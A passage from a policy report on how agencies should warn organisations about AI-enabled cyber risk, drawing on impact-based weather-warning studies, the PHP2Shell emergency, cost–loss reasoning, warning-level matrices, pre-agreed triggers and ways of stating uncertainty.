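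Weyrich and three colleagues interviewed 16 Swiss experts, including forecasters, emergency managers and insurers. Most wanted warnings to describe impacts and recommend actions, because people often guess wrongly. In a hailstorm, for instance, many Swiss householders lower their metal shutters to protect the windows, although hail damages shutters more often than glass. But the experts also feared that vague statements about impacts would make a warning look ridiculous, and that long ones would overwhelm readers.

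Damage is also harder to forecast than weather. Obermeier and Anderson compared the new American warnings with surveys of tornado damage and found that most of the warnings were false alarms, with or without a damage tag. Most of the tornadoes that warranted a damage tag did not get one.

### What people say they would do

Most experiments on impact-based warnings describe an imaginary storm to people and ask how they would respond. Some put participants in a position fairly close to that of a company manager.

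In Casteel's *Communicating Increased Risk* (2016), participants played the manager of a manufacturing plant as a tornado approached. They read standard and impact-based warnings, and at three points decided whether to close the plant and have employees take shelter. Casteel's *An Empirical Investigation of the National Weather Service's Impact Based Warnings* (2015) describes how participants read the warnings line by line and rated the likelihood of each decision from 0 to 100. At the first decision point, the two kinds of warning had given the same information, and the answers did not differ significantly. Participants became more likely to close the plant and shelter the staff once the extra text on the hazard and its impact appeared. Undergraduates and graduate students in emergency management responded in the same way. All the warnings included an instruction to take shelter, so the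 description of impacts had an effect beyond that of the instruction.

One weakness is that participants who see both kinds of warning can probably guess what the experimenter is testing. Another is that reading line by line may make people more careful than usual. Casteel (2017) raised the second problem in *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings* and designed a follow-up in which people from across the country read each warning as a whole.

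The largest effect comes from a study of flood warnings. For *Exploring protective decision-making in the context of impact-based flood warnings*, Meléndez-Landaverde, Werner and Verkade recruited 338 Europeans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half received warnings with a section on impacts, and half received the same warnings without it. Both versions ended with recommendations. Participants took on a series of roles, such as factory manager, restaurant owner, taxi driver and festival organiser, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to close or cancel.

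The impact text raised the average rating in every scenario. The type of warning accounted for 15.5% of the variation in answers, after allowing for participants' earlier experience of flood warnings. That corresponds to a gap of about 0.86 standard deviations between the groups (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers usually vary), which is large for a few lines of text.

The restaurant owner and the taxi driver were the least willing to stop work. Meléndez-Landaverde and colleagues suggest that these participants were protecting their income. But their scenarios also had the lowest chances of rain, 25% and 35%, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of lost income from that of doubt about the flood. Even in these two cases, the impact text raised the ratings by about 1.7 points.

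*The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions* (Potter, Kreft and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,364 New Zealanders about an imaginary windstorm. Half received an impact-based warning and half received one based on wind speed. The impact-based warning raised *risk perception* (people felt more threatened and concerned, and better understood what the wind might do) but not *intended action* (the precautions they planned to take). According to Weyrich's summary of the study, though, fewer people in the impact-based group said they would "do nothing differently", and more said they would check other sources. Most of the precautions on offer were modest, such as driving more carefully and securing loose items, and many people might take those after hearing only the wind speed.

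### Separating consequences from advice

In a 2017 experiment, published in 2018, Weyrich and colleagues tested whether the description of impacts or the advice made the difference. They asked German-speaking Swiss residents to imagine walking in the foothills of the Jura mountains when a thunderstorm warning arrived by phone. Each person received one of four messages: a standard warning, the same warning with recommendations, the same warning with impacts, or the same warning with both. After removing people who had answered unrealistically fast, the researchers had 1,121 responses. The table gives average agreement with three statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

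| Message | "I would stop the hike at once" | "I understand the threats to my safety" | "I know how to change my behaviour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard warning | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.83 |
| With recommendations | 3.95 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| With impacts | 4.01 | 4.05 | 3.95 |
| With both | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.26 |

Recommendations did more to help people understand the threat and what to do about it, while impacts did slightly more to make them say they would stop. Averaged over the four groups, adding impacts raised the intention to stop by 0.21 points and adding recommendations raised it by 0.15. Together they raised it by 0.36 points, or about 0.38 standard deviations, less than half the size of the flood result. (The thesis also prints an effect size of 1.31 for the standard warning against the other three combined. That cannot be right, since the averages and spreads it reports give about 0.2.)

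One of the recommendations was not to go hiking in the mountains, which is almost exactly what the first statement measured. Yet adding the recommendations to the standard warning raised the intention to stop by only 0.09 points, which could easily be chance. The hiking advice was one of eight items, which also covered swimming and driving on flooded roads, so readers may have missed it or thought it routine. They may also have needed a reason to give up their afternoon plans, which the impact text provided.

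More frightening language does not keep improving people's response to a warning. *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports two survey experiments in which residents of tornado-prone parts of the United States read about consequences of differing severity. According to Weyrich, describing the consequences improved people's stated response for the three weakest of six tornado categories, but beyond a certain point, making the damage sound worse made no further difference. Weyrich also summarises an experiment in which Perreault, Houston and Wilkins compared ordinary and deliberately scary tornado warnings on television and radio. The scary warnings didn't change what people intended to do, and people found them less credible than the ordinary ones.

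Severe consequences don't make up for a low probability either. The colour of a British weather warning depends on both likelihood and impact, so an amber warning can mean a severe event that will probably not happen. In *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, Taylor (2023) found that this kind of warning produced the least concern, trust and intention to act of the amber warnings tested. An agency that warns of a rare but disastrous AI attack should expect the same reaction.

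### What people did when the wind was real

Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2020), in *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, tested the two kinds of warning in real weather. From December 2018 to February 2019, the Swiss weather app Wetter-Alarm randomly sent its users either a standard wind warning or one with impacts added. Each warning linked to a short survey that users could answer until the wind had passed. The researchers analysed 2,615 responses. Their results on behaviour come from the 1,426 respondents (about 54%) who said the wind would affect their safety or routine.

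The impact-based warnings made no detectable difference to what people did. The *p*-value was 0.963, so if the two kinds of warning were equally effective, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 96% of the time. The experiment was also large enough to suggest that the effect was small or zero. If about half of the 1,426 people received each version, the result rules out an effect of more than about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. In the hiking experiment, the equivalent comparison (recommendations with and without impacts) showed an effect of about 0.29 standard deviations.

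Lead time, the time between a warning and the event, did matter. People who read the warning during the wind, or up to six hours before it, reported a stronger response than people who read it earlier. Lead time accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour, and the severity of the wind for about 1%.

However, the effect of lead time is less certain than it looks because of how the researchers scored behaviour. Their scale ran from 1 for planning no action, through 2 and 3 for planning to adapt or cancel activities, to 4 and 5 for having already done so. Someone who reads a warning at breakfast about wind in the evening has had little chance to act, so even a firm plan to stay at home would score 3 at most, while someone who slows down a little in the middle of the storm would score 4. Part of the apparent advantage of late warnings may therefore come from the scale, and the result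 is not a good reason to hold a warning back until the danger is close.

### Why the surveys and the field disagree

Weyrich and colleagues think fear explains the difference. They argue that someone imagining a storm at a desk has time to reason about its consequences, while someone in real danger reacts to fear, which a standard warning is enough to trigger.

The study's own data give this explanation little support. The app users weren't very frightened. Their answers to a set of questions about feelings averaged about 2.1 out of 5. Their concern for their safety averaged about 2, compared with 3.3 to 3.7 among the imaginary hikers. If fear had crowded out reasoning, the impact text should also have helped most when people read it many hours ahead and had time to think, but the experiment showed no such pattern.

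A simpler explanation is that the impact text contained little that people didn't already know. For moderate wind, it listed traffic delays, overturned objects and falling branches. The hikers, by contrast, read about flash floods and landslides in a thunderstorm of the second-highest category. No very severe wind occurred during the app experiment. Its users had also chosen to install a weather app, so they probably knew more about wind than most people.

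Both versions of the app warning also included advice, which most European weather services leave out of their standard warnings. The advice may have left less for the impact text to add. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because both groups in the flood experiment also received advice, and the impact text still had a large effect.

The surveys also measured intentions, which many people don't carry out. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024) measured both intentions and actions in computer security. Of the participants with a leaked password, 62.6% said they would change it, but far fewer did. One group had read about the threat, another had read instructions, a third had read both, and a control group had read neither. People who had read only about the threat were the most likely to say they would change their password, while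 those who had read both were the most likely to change it. The differences were small, and across all four groups they could have been due to chance, but the pattern suggests that people who have decided to act still benefit from being shown how.

Fear may still matter in more dangerous weather. *Identification of maladaptive behavioural patterns in response to extreme weather events*, a 2024 study, surveyed Italians who had lived through the storm Vaia. About 90% said they had taken at least one precaution before the day of the storm, such as securing loose objects, and 31% said they had taken precautions in the months afterwards. More fearful people did more at every stage, and the link was strongest after the storm. Because people were recalling both their fear and their actions, the study cannot show that one caused the other. The drop from 90% to 31% is also hard to interpret, because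 someone who has already pruned a dangerous tree doesn't need to do it again.

Later research has produced more new designs than firm answers. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, published in 2025, compares the familiar hurricane categories, based on wind speed alone, with a scale that also covers hazards such as flooding. The researchers expected the new scale to make people more willing to evacuate when wind was not the main danger, and a pilot with 401 participants gave initial support. *Creating effective flood warnings*, a critical review, lists 21 elements of a flood warning and finds that the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Building the evidence on effective early warning systems* notes a lack of systematic reviews of whether early warning systems work, and the foundation is now conducting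 one.

### From hours of danger to months

These findings may only partly apply to a hospital or a manufacturer reading about AI. The participants were mostly members of the public, deciding for themselves about a storm that would arrive within hours. An organisation has months, and several people usually have to agree before it spends money or interrupts a service. Participants who imagined being plant managers or restaurant owners had to weigh other people's safety, but none of them had to persuade a finance director or lost a day's takings by closing. Studies of what organisations do with security advice, covered in a later section, are a better guide to whether they act.

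There are still two reasons to expect that descriptions of consequences would help organisations at least as much as they help the public. Managers will normally read an AI warning at a desk, with time to discuss it, which are the conditions in which the surveys found an effect. They also know much less about AI hazards than the public knows about weather. Most adults can picture what a strong wind does to a street, but very few hospital managers can work out what 12 successful runs on a cyber range would mean for their wards.

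The long lead time makes it easier to put off acting on the warning. A board that reads about a danger next year can keep postponing its decision from one meeting to the next, whereas a family that reads about a flood due tonight has to decide today. None of these experiments tested a warning about a danger months away, so they can't show whether a clear description of consequences would prevent that delay. An agency can at least set a deadline for the action, even when it can't say when the danger will arrive.

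Security agencies also lack the kind of data that forecasters use. The impact text in the flood experiment came from a UK Met Office table that describes how floods of different severity affect the public. No comparable table links an AI test score to days of lost appointments or missed deliveries, so agencies would need help from organisations that record these losses, such as health services, insurers and trade associations.

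The Zero Energy result shows what the rewriting involves. **The wording, deadlines and lengths of disruption below are invented.** A standard warning might read:

> An AI model took control of a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and no security team was defending the network.

For a hospital, an impact-based warning with a recommended action might read:

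> AI models are getting better at spreading through a network once an attacker is inside. In a hospital, such an attack could lock staff out of patient records, test results and theatre lists for several days. You might have to cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere. Criminals cannot easily use the most capable models yet, but may be able to by mid-2027. By the end of January, rehearse one shift in one department without electronic records, and write down what staff could not do.

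For a small manufacturer:

> If an attacker gets into your office computers, AI tools could help them reach your orders, drawings and delivery schedules. Your machines might still run, but you would not know what to make or where to send it, and you could miss deliveries for a week or more. Criminals already use cheaper AI models against firms with familiar security weaknesses. By the end of January, ask whoever looks after your IT to store a copy of your orders and drawings away from the office network, and check that you can open it.

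Neither of the longer versions mentions Zero Energy or the number of runs. The test supports only the statement about spreading through a network, and only for undefended networks. The details about wards, orders and days of disruption have to come from another source. An agency that lacks them should ask the hospital to estimate how long it could work without its records, because an invented figure would damage trust in the next warning. Each version also includes only one request, since the hiking experiment suggests that readers can easily overlook the important item in a long list.

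Agencies may not have the staff time to write a separate version for every sector. The contrast between the wind warnings and the other experiments suggests starting with the readers who would find it hardest to work out the consequences themselves. For example, a large hospital that has already lost its records system once knows how that affects its wards, but the owner of a 30-person factory may never have thought about what happens if the machines still work but the order book is unavailable.

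## Deciding when to warn and at what level

Once an agency knows what a danger could do and to whom, it has to choose what kind of message to send. Standing advice suits most new AI capabilities, because the rise in risk has no foreseeable end. An alert suits a danger that recipients can check for, that is concentrated in a few days or weeks, and that a specific action will reduce. A flaw in widely used software usually meets those conditions as soon as attackers know about it.

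### The PHP emergency

The programming language PHP runs up to 70% of the world's websites. On 20 October 2026 its maintainers announced that they would release fixes for two critical flaws the next day, and leaks suggested that the flaws could let an outsider take control of a web server. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, issued its advisory *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) on the evening of the announcement, before any technical details were public. NCSC's *Critical security issue affecting PHP* gave British organisations the expected hour of the release. The agency asked them to list their PHP systems, starting with those reachable from the internet, and to consider taking offline any that they could not fix at once.

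The agencies had good reason not to wait for details. Attackers first tried to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reported that someone had also published a working attack online before the fixes came out. A few maintainers had known of one bug for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), but the emergency began only when attackers learned where to look.

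By 26 October, five days after the fixes, the feared wave of break-ins had not come, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, and one researcher had logged 35 successful attacks on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. Nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation, and the security firm Unit 42 had withdrawn its earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. The lull may not have lasted, since by 4 November Ferreira had reported that a new form of the attack "ravages servers". In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

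When PHP's maintainers learned of a third PHP2Shell flaw, they judged that only a very unlikely combination of settings would make it dangerous, so they left the fix for a routine release rather than an emergency one (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*).

The Zero Energy announcement gave organisations no product to look for and no fix to install. The NCSC's advice that day, as KBY Technologies summarised it, was to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours. Organisations could follow that advice at any time, so standing advice was the right form for it. A new capability would justify an alert if it came with a date, for example if a company announced that it would release an equally capable open-weight model in three weeks.

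### When protection pays

How likely does harm have to be before an organisation should act? Meteorologists have a simple answer, the *cost–loss rule*. Suppose that a protective measure costs *C*, that an attack would cause a loss *L*, and that the measure cuts the chance of the attack succeeding by a share *r*. If the chance of the loss without protection is *p*, an organisation that does nothing expects to lose *pL*. One that acts pays *C* and still expects to lose (1 − *r*)*pL*. Acting is cheaper when

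*C* + (1 − *r*)*pL* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C* / (*rL*).

An organisation should take a protective measure when the probability of harm exceeds the cost–loss ratio, which is the cost of the measure divided by the loss it can prevent (*rL*).

The figures in these two examples are invented. An engineering firm learns of a flaw like the ones in PHP. Switching off its web systems until it can install the fix would cost £20,000 in lost work. A break-in would cost £1 million, and switching off would only halve the chance of one, because attackers may already be inside. The preventable loss is therefore £500,000, so the firm should switch off if the chance of a break-in is above 20,000 / 500,000, or 4%. An online shop faces the same flaw and the same preventable loss, but switching off would cost it £150,000 in sales, so its threshold is 150,000 / 500,000, or 30%.

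| Chance of a break-in | Engineering firm: average gain from switching off | Online shop: average gain from switching off |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −£10,000 | −£140,000 |
| 15% | +£55,000 | −£75,000 |
| 40% | +£180,000 | +£50,000 |

No single public threshold suits both the shop and the engineering firm. If an agency told everyone to switch off at 4%, the shop would lose £130,000 on average each time the chance was just 4%. If the agency waited for 30%, the firm would be unprotected at 29%, when acting would have saved it £125,000 on average. A threshold of 15% would still be too late for the firm and too early for the shop.

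A better approach is to state the likelihood and ask for easy actions at low probabilities and disruptive ones at high probabilities. The NCSC's PHP alert partly did this, because it asked everyone to prepare to update and only those who couldn't update at once to consider going offline. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media UK that the lack of mass attacks did "not change the response", by which he meant that teams should still install the fixes. That is right for an update that takes an afternoon, but it doesn't settle whether to close a busy website. EconoTimes' *PHP Security Flaws Put Website Uptime at Risk After Dutch Shutdowns* (2026) shows that some public bodies in the Netherlands did take websites offline.

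The rule also explains why standing advice and alerts should recommend different measures. Lasting measures are worthwhile at probabilities too low to justify a shutdown. The engineering firm's shutdown protects it for a day or two, so the chance of a break-in during those days has to exceed 4%. If the firm could instead halve the risk for five years by spending £20,000 on removing old equipment from the internet, the 4% would apply to the whole five years, which is about 0.8% a year.

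An agency may also want firms to act earlier than they would choose to. If a break-in would cost the engineering firm's customers another £1.5 million, and the measure halves that risk too, the total preventable loss is £1.25 million and the threshold falls to 1.6%. A firm that counts only its own losses would still use the 4% threshold.

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-driven attack to within a few percentage points, but decisions often don't require that precision. In the earlier example of the clinics and the bank, the clinics' yearly chance of a serious break-in could have been anywhere from 2% to 96%. An inexpensive measure that is worth buying when the chance is above 4% would make sense across almost all of that range. The bank's range, 0.01% to 40%, lies on both sides of almost any threshold, so better estimates would be worth paying for.

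### When false alarms cost attention

The rule so far assumes that everyone acts on every warning. In Roulston and Smith's model (*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, 2004), the more false alarms a warning system produces, the fewer people act on its warnings. They found that the best threshold for issuing a warning is then higher than the cost–loss ratio, because each doubtful warning also weakens the response to the next one.

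In an invented example of this effect, an agency has 100 occasions to warn firms like the engineering firm to switch off. The chance of a break-in is 2% on 60 of them, 10% on 25, 30% on 10 and 70% on 5. The table shows the average value of the warnings to each firm (losses prevented minus the cost of acting), first if every firm always acts, and then if the share of firms that act equals the share of warnings that come true.

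| Agency warns above | Warnings | False alarm ratio | Value if all firms act | Value if false alarms reduce response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 78% | £3.70 million | £0.83 million |
| 20% | 15 | 57% | £2.95 million | £1.28 million |
| 50% | 5 | 30% | £1.65 million | £1.16 million |

If firms always act on warnings, the agency should warn at 4%, as the cost–loss rule requires. If they lose patience this quickly, it should wait for 20%, even though it then gives no warning on 25 occasions when acting would have paid. But if false alarms reduced the response only half as much, 4% would again be the best of the three thresholds, at £2.27 million compared with £2.11 million for 20%. An agency therefore needs to know how its own readers react to false alarms. The field evidence on this, discussed later, is mixed.

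The model also assumes that all warnings are equally demanding. An agency can avoid part of the problem by issuing lower-level warnings in doubtful cases, with less demanding requests.

### The Met Office matrix

The UK Met Office has used such levels for its severe weather warnings since 2011. Forecasters rate, on four-point scales, how likely the weather is to cause trouble and how bad it would be, and the two ratings together set the warning's colour. Yellow is the lowest level, amber is more serious, and red is for dangerous weather that forecasters are confident will have severe effects. Each warning has a start and end time, and forecasters can raise, lower or withdraw it as the forecast changes.

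A severe event that will probably not happen can get a yellow or amber warning, depending on how unlikely it is, but never a red one. A yellow warning can therefore mean either minor disruption that most people in the area should expect or a small chance of something far worse. The Met Office shows which it means by printing the matrix with each warning and marking the square that applies.

A reader who sees only the colour misses this distinction, which affects what they should do. Minor disruption that is almost certain calls for a small adjustment, such as leaving earlier for work, while a small chance of disaster calls for preparations that someone can complete quickly if the chance rises. Taylor's finding about amber warnings for unlikely but severe events suggests that warnings of this second kind are also harder to get across. Most AI warnings to well-defended organisations will be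 of that kind.

### America's terror colours

In March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism, from green ("low") through blue, yellow and orange to red ("severe"). The national level never fell below yellow in nine years, and it rose temporarily to orange several times. The government used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. It then kept the level for air travel at orange until the system ended in 2011.

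A colour didn't identify the threat or its target, and most people could do nothing differently when the level was orange. A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the public had lost confidence in it. Officials also had little incentive to lower the level, since they would take the blame if an attack followed, while keeping it high did them no easily measurable harm.

The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, started in April 2011 without colours. The Department of Homeland Security can issue an "elevated" alert for a credible threat or an "imminent" one for a threat that is also specific and impending. Each alert describes the threat as far as secrecy allows, recommends actions and expires on a set date unless officials extend it.

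This design ended the permanent orange level but set a very high threshold for issuing an alert. By December 2015 the department had issued no alerts, and it added a third product, the "bulletin", for general trends that didn't involve a specific threat. Bulletins also expire, but the department has often replaced an expired one with a similar one. An organisation that issues only alerts will eventually need to give standing advice as well, and if that advice must also have an end date, the organisation will keep renewing it.

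### A matrix for AI-related risk

A security agency could adapt the Met Office's approach if it specified the period a warning covers and whose risk the level describes, both of which weather forecasters can leave implicit. A storm warning covers a day or so, but "likely" means little for AI attacks unless the reader knows whether it refers to this month or this decade. If each of 200 hospitals has an independent 0.5% chance of a severe attack, the chance that at least one of them suffers one is 63%. A severe attack is then likely from a minister's point of view but very unlikely from a hospital manager's. Because the level has to guide the manager, it should describe the risk to one typical organisation in a named group.

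In the matrix below, likelihood means the chance that such an organisation suffers the harm within three months. The boundaries are proposals.

| Likelihood in three months | Minor: hours of disruption | Serious: days without a main service | Severe: danger to life, or two weeks or more without an essential service |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (over 40%) | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| Medium (10–40%) | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
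| Low (1–10%) | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| Very low (under 1%) | Green | Green | Yellow |

At green, organisations would follow the standing advice. At yellow, they would complete one named measure by a set date. At amber, they would act within days and accept some disruption. At red, they would disconnect systems until the agency gives a condition for reconnecting them.

In the December case, an attack on a large hospital or water company with security staff on duty at night could endanger lives, so the impact is severe. The disagreement about where the case belongs is over likelihood.

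There is a case for rating the likelihood over the next three months "very low", which would make the warning yellow. Until March, few people outside OpenAI's approved users are likely to have a model this capable. The test network also had no defenders, and the models in effect started inside it. NCSC's November release forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which is consistent with a very low figure for any one operator. If that meant one severe attack somewhere in the country by November 2028, with every month equally likely, the chance in any three months would be about one in eight. Divided evenly among 200 operators, that is under 0.1% each.

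The first reason to choose "low", and therefore amber, is that people have predicted the pace of AI progress badly. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, on Zero Energy: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Attackers also already buy illegally resold access to commercial models. Many operators share suppliers, so one successful attack could affect dozens of them at once. Finally, a water company may need a year to replace old equipment, and a warning level based on the next three months would then rise too late to help it.

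Yellow looks like the better choice. Slow repairs are a reason for firm, funded standing advice rather than for amber, because an amber level would not get the equipment replaced any sooner. The other arguments for amber show that the estimate could be wrong, and the agency can deal with that by deciding now what would make it change the level.

The earlier example of the clinics and the bank supports the same conclusion. Converted to three months, the clinics' chance of a serious break-in was about 5% before the test result and 6% after it. With 15 days of disruption, their warning level is amber in both cases. The bank's chance rose sixfold, from about 0.05% to 0.3%, but with three days of disruption its level stayed green. On these invented figures, the biggest test result of the year changes neither level. This will frustrate anyone who wants the level to reflect the news, and it hides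 a large relative change from the bank. But the bank doesn't need to do anything within days, and it can learn from an explanation in the standing advice that its safety margin has shrunk.

### Triggers agreed in advance

If officials decide the warning level from scratch after each evaluation result, they will face pressure from the media, ministers and companies. They can reduce that pressure by agreeing beforehand which events will raise the level. AI companies already do something similar in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling dangerous capabilities.

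Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "alert thresholds" below the capability levels the company considers dangerous. A model that crosses one may reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyber attack but had not reached the dangerous level, and it started preparing its response. The margin gives the company time to act. A warning body needs that time even more because it has to get thousands of organisations to act.

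OpenAI's trigger for acting on Astra was that it couldn't show the model was below the threshold for "Critical" cyber capability. It didn't wait for proof that the model was above it. On 7 August the company said that it could not rule out this level of capability in the unfinished model, and it paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). By 18 August it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes stronger monitoring and security in response. On 1 September it said it would limit the model's full cyber capability to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). AISI published its Zero Energy result 116 days after the 7 August announcement. A public body with a trigger tied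 to such announcements could have used those four months to find out which sectors were exposed and to draft its advice.

Most company frameworks would make poor models for a public body in other respects. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best was 34%. Ideally, a framework pairs each risk threshold with a safeguard required when a model reaches it. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" to keep discretion over drastic steps like a pause. The scores measure only what the companies wrote. OpenAI's pause shows that a company may do more than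 its critics expect from its framework, but outsiders couldn't have predicted that pause, and hospitals need to predict what an agency will do.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, recommends tying triggers to events that anyone can observe, such as an AI system completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own. In the report, these events would prompt governments to revise their plans. That is a looser use than raising an alert level, but triggers should be just as observable in both cases. A set of triggers for the December case could look like this.

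| Observable event | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| A company says it cannot rule out a dangerous cyber capability in a coming model | Drafts sector advice and checks its contact lists; publishes nothing yet |
| An open-weight model solves Zero Energy in any run | Reviews the level within two days, with amber as the default for essential services |
| Investigators confirm that an AI-driven attack got past a security team on duty | Raises the level for that sector to at least amber |
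| Attackers start using a flaw in a widely used product | Issues an alert to the product's owners the same day, whatever the general level |

The second trigger uses "any run" because a handful of runs can establish little, and waiting for a more certain result would give attackers time to use the model first. Occasionally, a review will take a few days of analysts' time and end with no change.

### Lowering a level when the hazard stays

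Raising a warning level is easier than lowering it, because advances in AI capability give officials new reasons to raise it every few months and no obvious reason to lower it. An alert about a product at least has a natural end for each organisation. The owner of a PHP website could go back online after installing the fix, even though other owners would stay exposed for months. On 26 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the two PHP flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are actively using and gave federal civilian agencies until 29 October to install the fixes, according to Kelly (2026), in *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. That date was the deadline for installing the fixes. An alert also needs a condition for when it expires, such as "this alert ends for you when every PHP system you run has the new version".

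An agency can justify lowering the general level on two grounds. The first is better protection, because the matrix measures the chance of harm to an organisation, which depends only partly on the model's ability. The clinics in the earlier example roughly halved their chance of a break-in by closing half of their ways in, even though attackers were as capable as before. If surveys showed that most hospitals had done the same, the agency could lower the level for hospitals even in a month when a new model beat all previous evaluation scores.

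The other ground for lowering the level is that an emergency measure has become routine. If the agency asks for updates within hours under an amber warning, and most organisations work that way a year later, it can move the request into the standing advice and return the level to yellow. The colour then shows how much more than usual an organisation should do. Some readers will take a lower colour to mean that AI has become less dangerous, so the agency has to publish the trend in capability separately and say in the notice lowering the level that capability is still rising.

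Warning levels won't come down reliably if officials have to volunteer to lower them, as the American colour-coded terrorism alerts showed. If warnings expire by default, officials have to justify keeping them. The December notice, for instance, could take effect at yellow and lapse on 1 March 2027 unless a named official renews it and publishes the evidence for doing so. To prevent the routine renewals seen with the later American bulletins, the agency could allow at most two renewals. After that, it would have to make the measures part of its standing advice or explain what new danger justifies another warning.

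## Stating how uncertain the warning is

Whatever warning level an agency chooses, readers will want to know how sure the agency is. A good warning separately states how likely the harm is, how strong the evidence is, and how soon the evidence may be out of date, because each uncertainty calls for a different response.

### Probability, confidence and shelf life

Probability is the chance that the harm occurs, and analytic confidence is the quality of the evidence behind that probability. Suppose someone has tossed a coin a thousand times and got about 500 heads. They also have a slightly bent coin that they have never tossed. Their best estimate of the chance of heads may be 50% for both coins, but ten tosses of each would barely change the estimate for the first coin and could change the estimate for the second a lot.

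Evidence also has a shelf life, which is how long readers can rely on it before something newer should replace it. An invented flood warning shows how an agency might write all three:

| What is uncertain | Wording |
|---|---|
| Probability | "There is a 30% chance that the river reaches Mill Street before noon on Friday." |
| Confidence | "Our confidence in this figure is moderate, because one of the two gauges upstream is not working." |
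| Shelf life | "We will replace this forecast at 6 p.m., when we have the new rainfall figures." |

British intelligence analysts have formal rules for stating probability and confidence. Under the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), they should rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They should then explain why doubt remains and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

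Under these rules, the confidence rating partly reflects how quickly the evidence goes out of date. An AI warning should state this in a separate sentence, because thin evidence needs more testing, while ageing evidence needs a review date. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the evidence was about three weeks old when organisations first read it. At AISI's estimated pace, the length of task that models can complete grows by only about a tenth in three weeks, but almost sixfold in a year. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely to be out of date.

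The forecasts have also been consistently too low. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. Forecasters who keep guessing too low should raise their estimates as well as widen their ranges. Until they do, a warning should say that its figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

A confidence rating applies to one judgement, not to a whole subject. On the evidence from Zero Energy, an analyst could have high confidence that the Astra models can take over that network from a foothold, moderate confidence that they could do the same to a poorly defended company's network, and low confidence in any figure for attacks on hospitals this winter. A notice that gave "moderate confidence" for all three claims would mislead readers about at least two of them.

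Readers easily confuse confidence with probability. *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2023) found this among both intelligence analysts and members of the public. The analyst's stated confidence level affected people's estimate of the probability more than the width of the range they put around it. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the American rules for intelligence analysis, forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Security agencies could easily adopt that rule.

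### Three official scales

Many organisations express probability in words and publish a scale that defines those words. The UK's scale is the Probability Yardstick. The table compares it with the scale in Directive 203 and the one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

| UK yardstick | US Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance: up to 5% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |
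| Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: under 10% |
| Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: under 33% |
| Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | More likely than not: over 50% |
| Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: over 66% |
| Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: over 90% |
| Almost certain: 95% or more | Almost certainly: 95–99% | Virtually certain: over 99% |

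The UK figures are approximate and leave gaps between bands, so no term covers 7% or 52%. The IPCC's bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely".

The scales also differ. A 40% chance is a "realistic possibility" to a British analyst and "unlikely" to an American one. An 85% chance is "very likely" to an American analyst but "likely" to a climate scientist. When the Five Eyes agencies sign a joint statement, a British and an American official could therefore agree on a word while disagreeing about the probability. If the text included numbers, they would notice the disagreement before publication.

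### What readers take the words to mean

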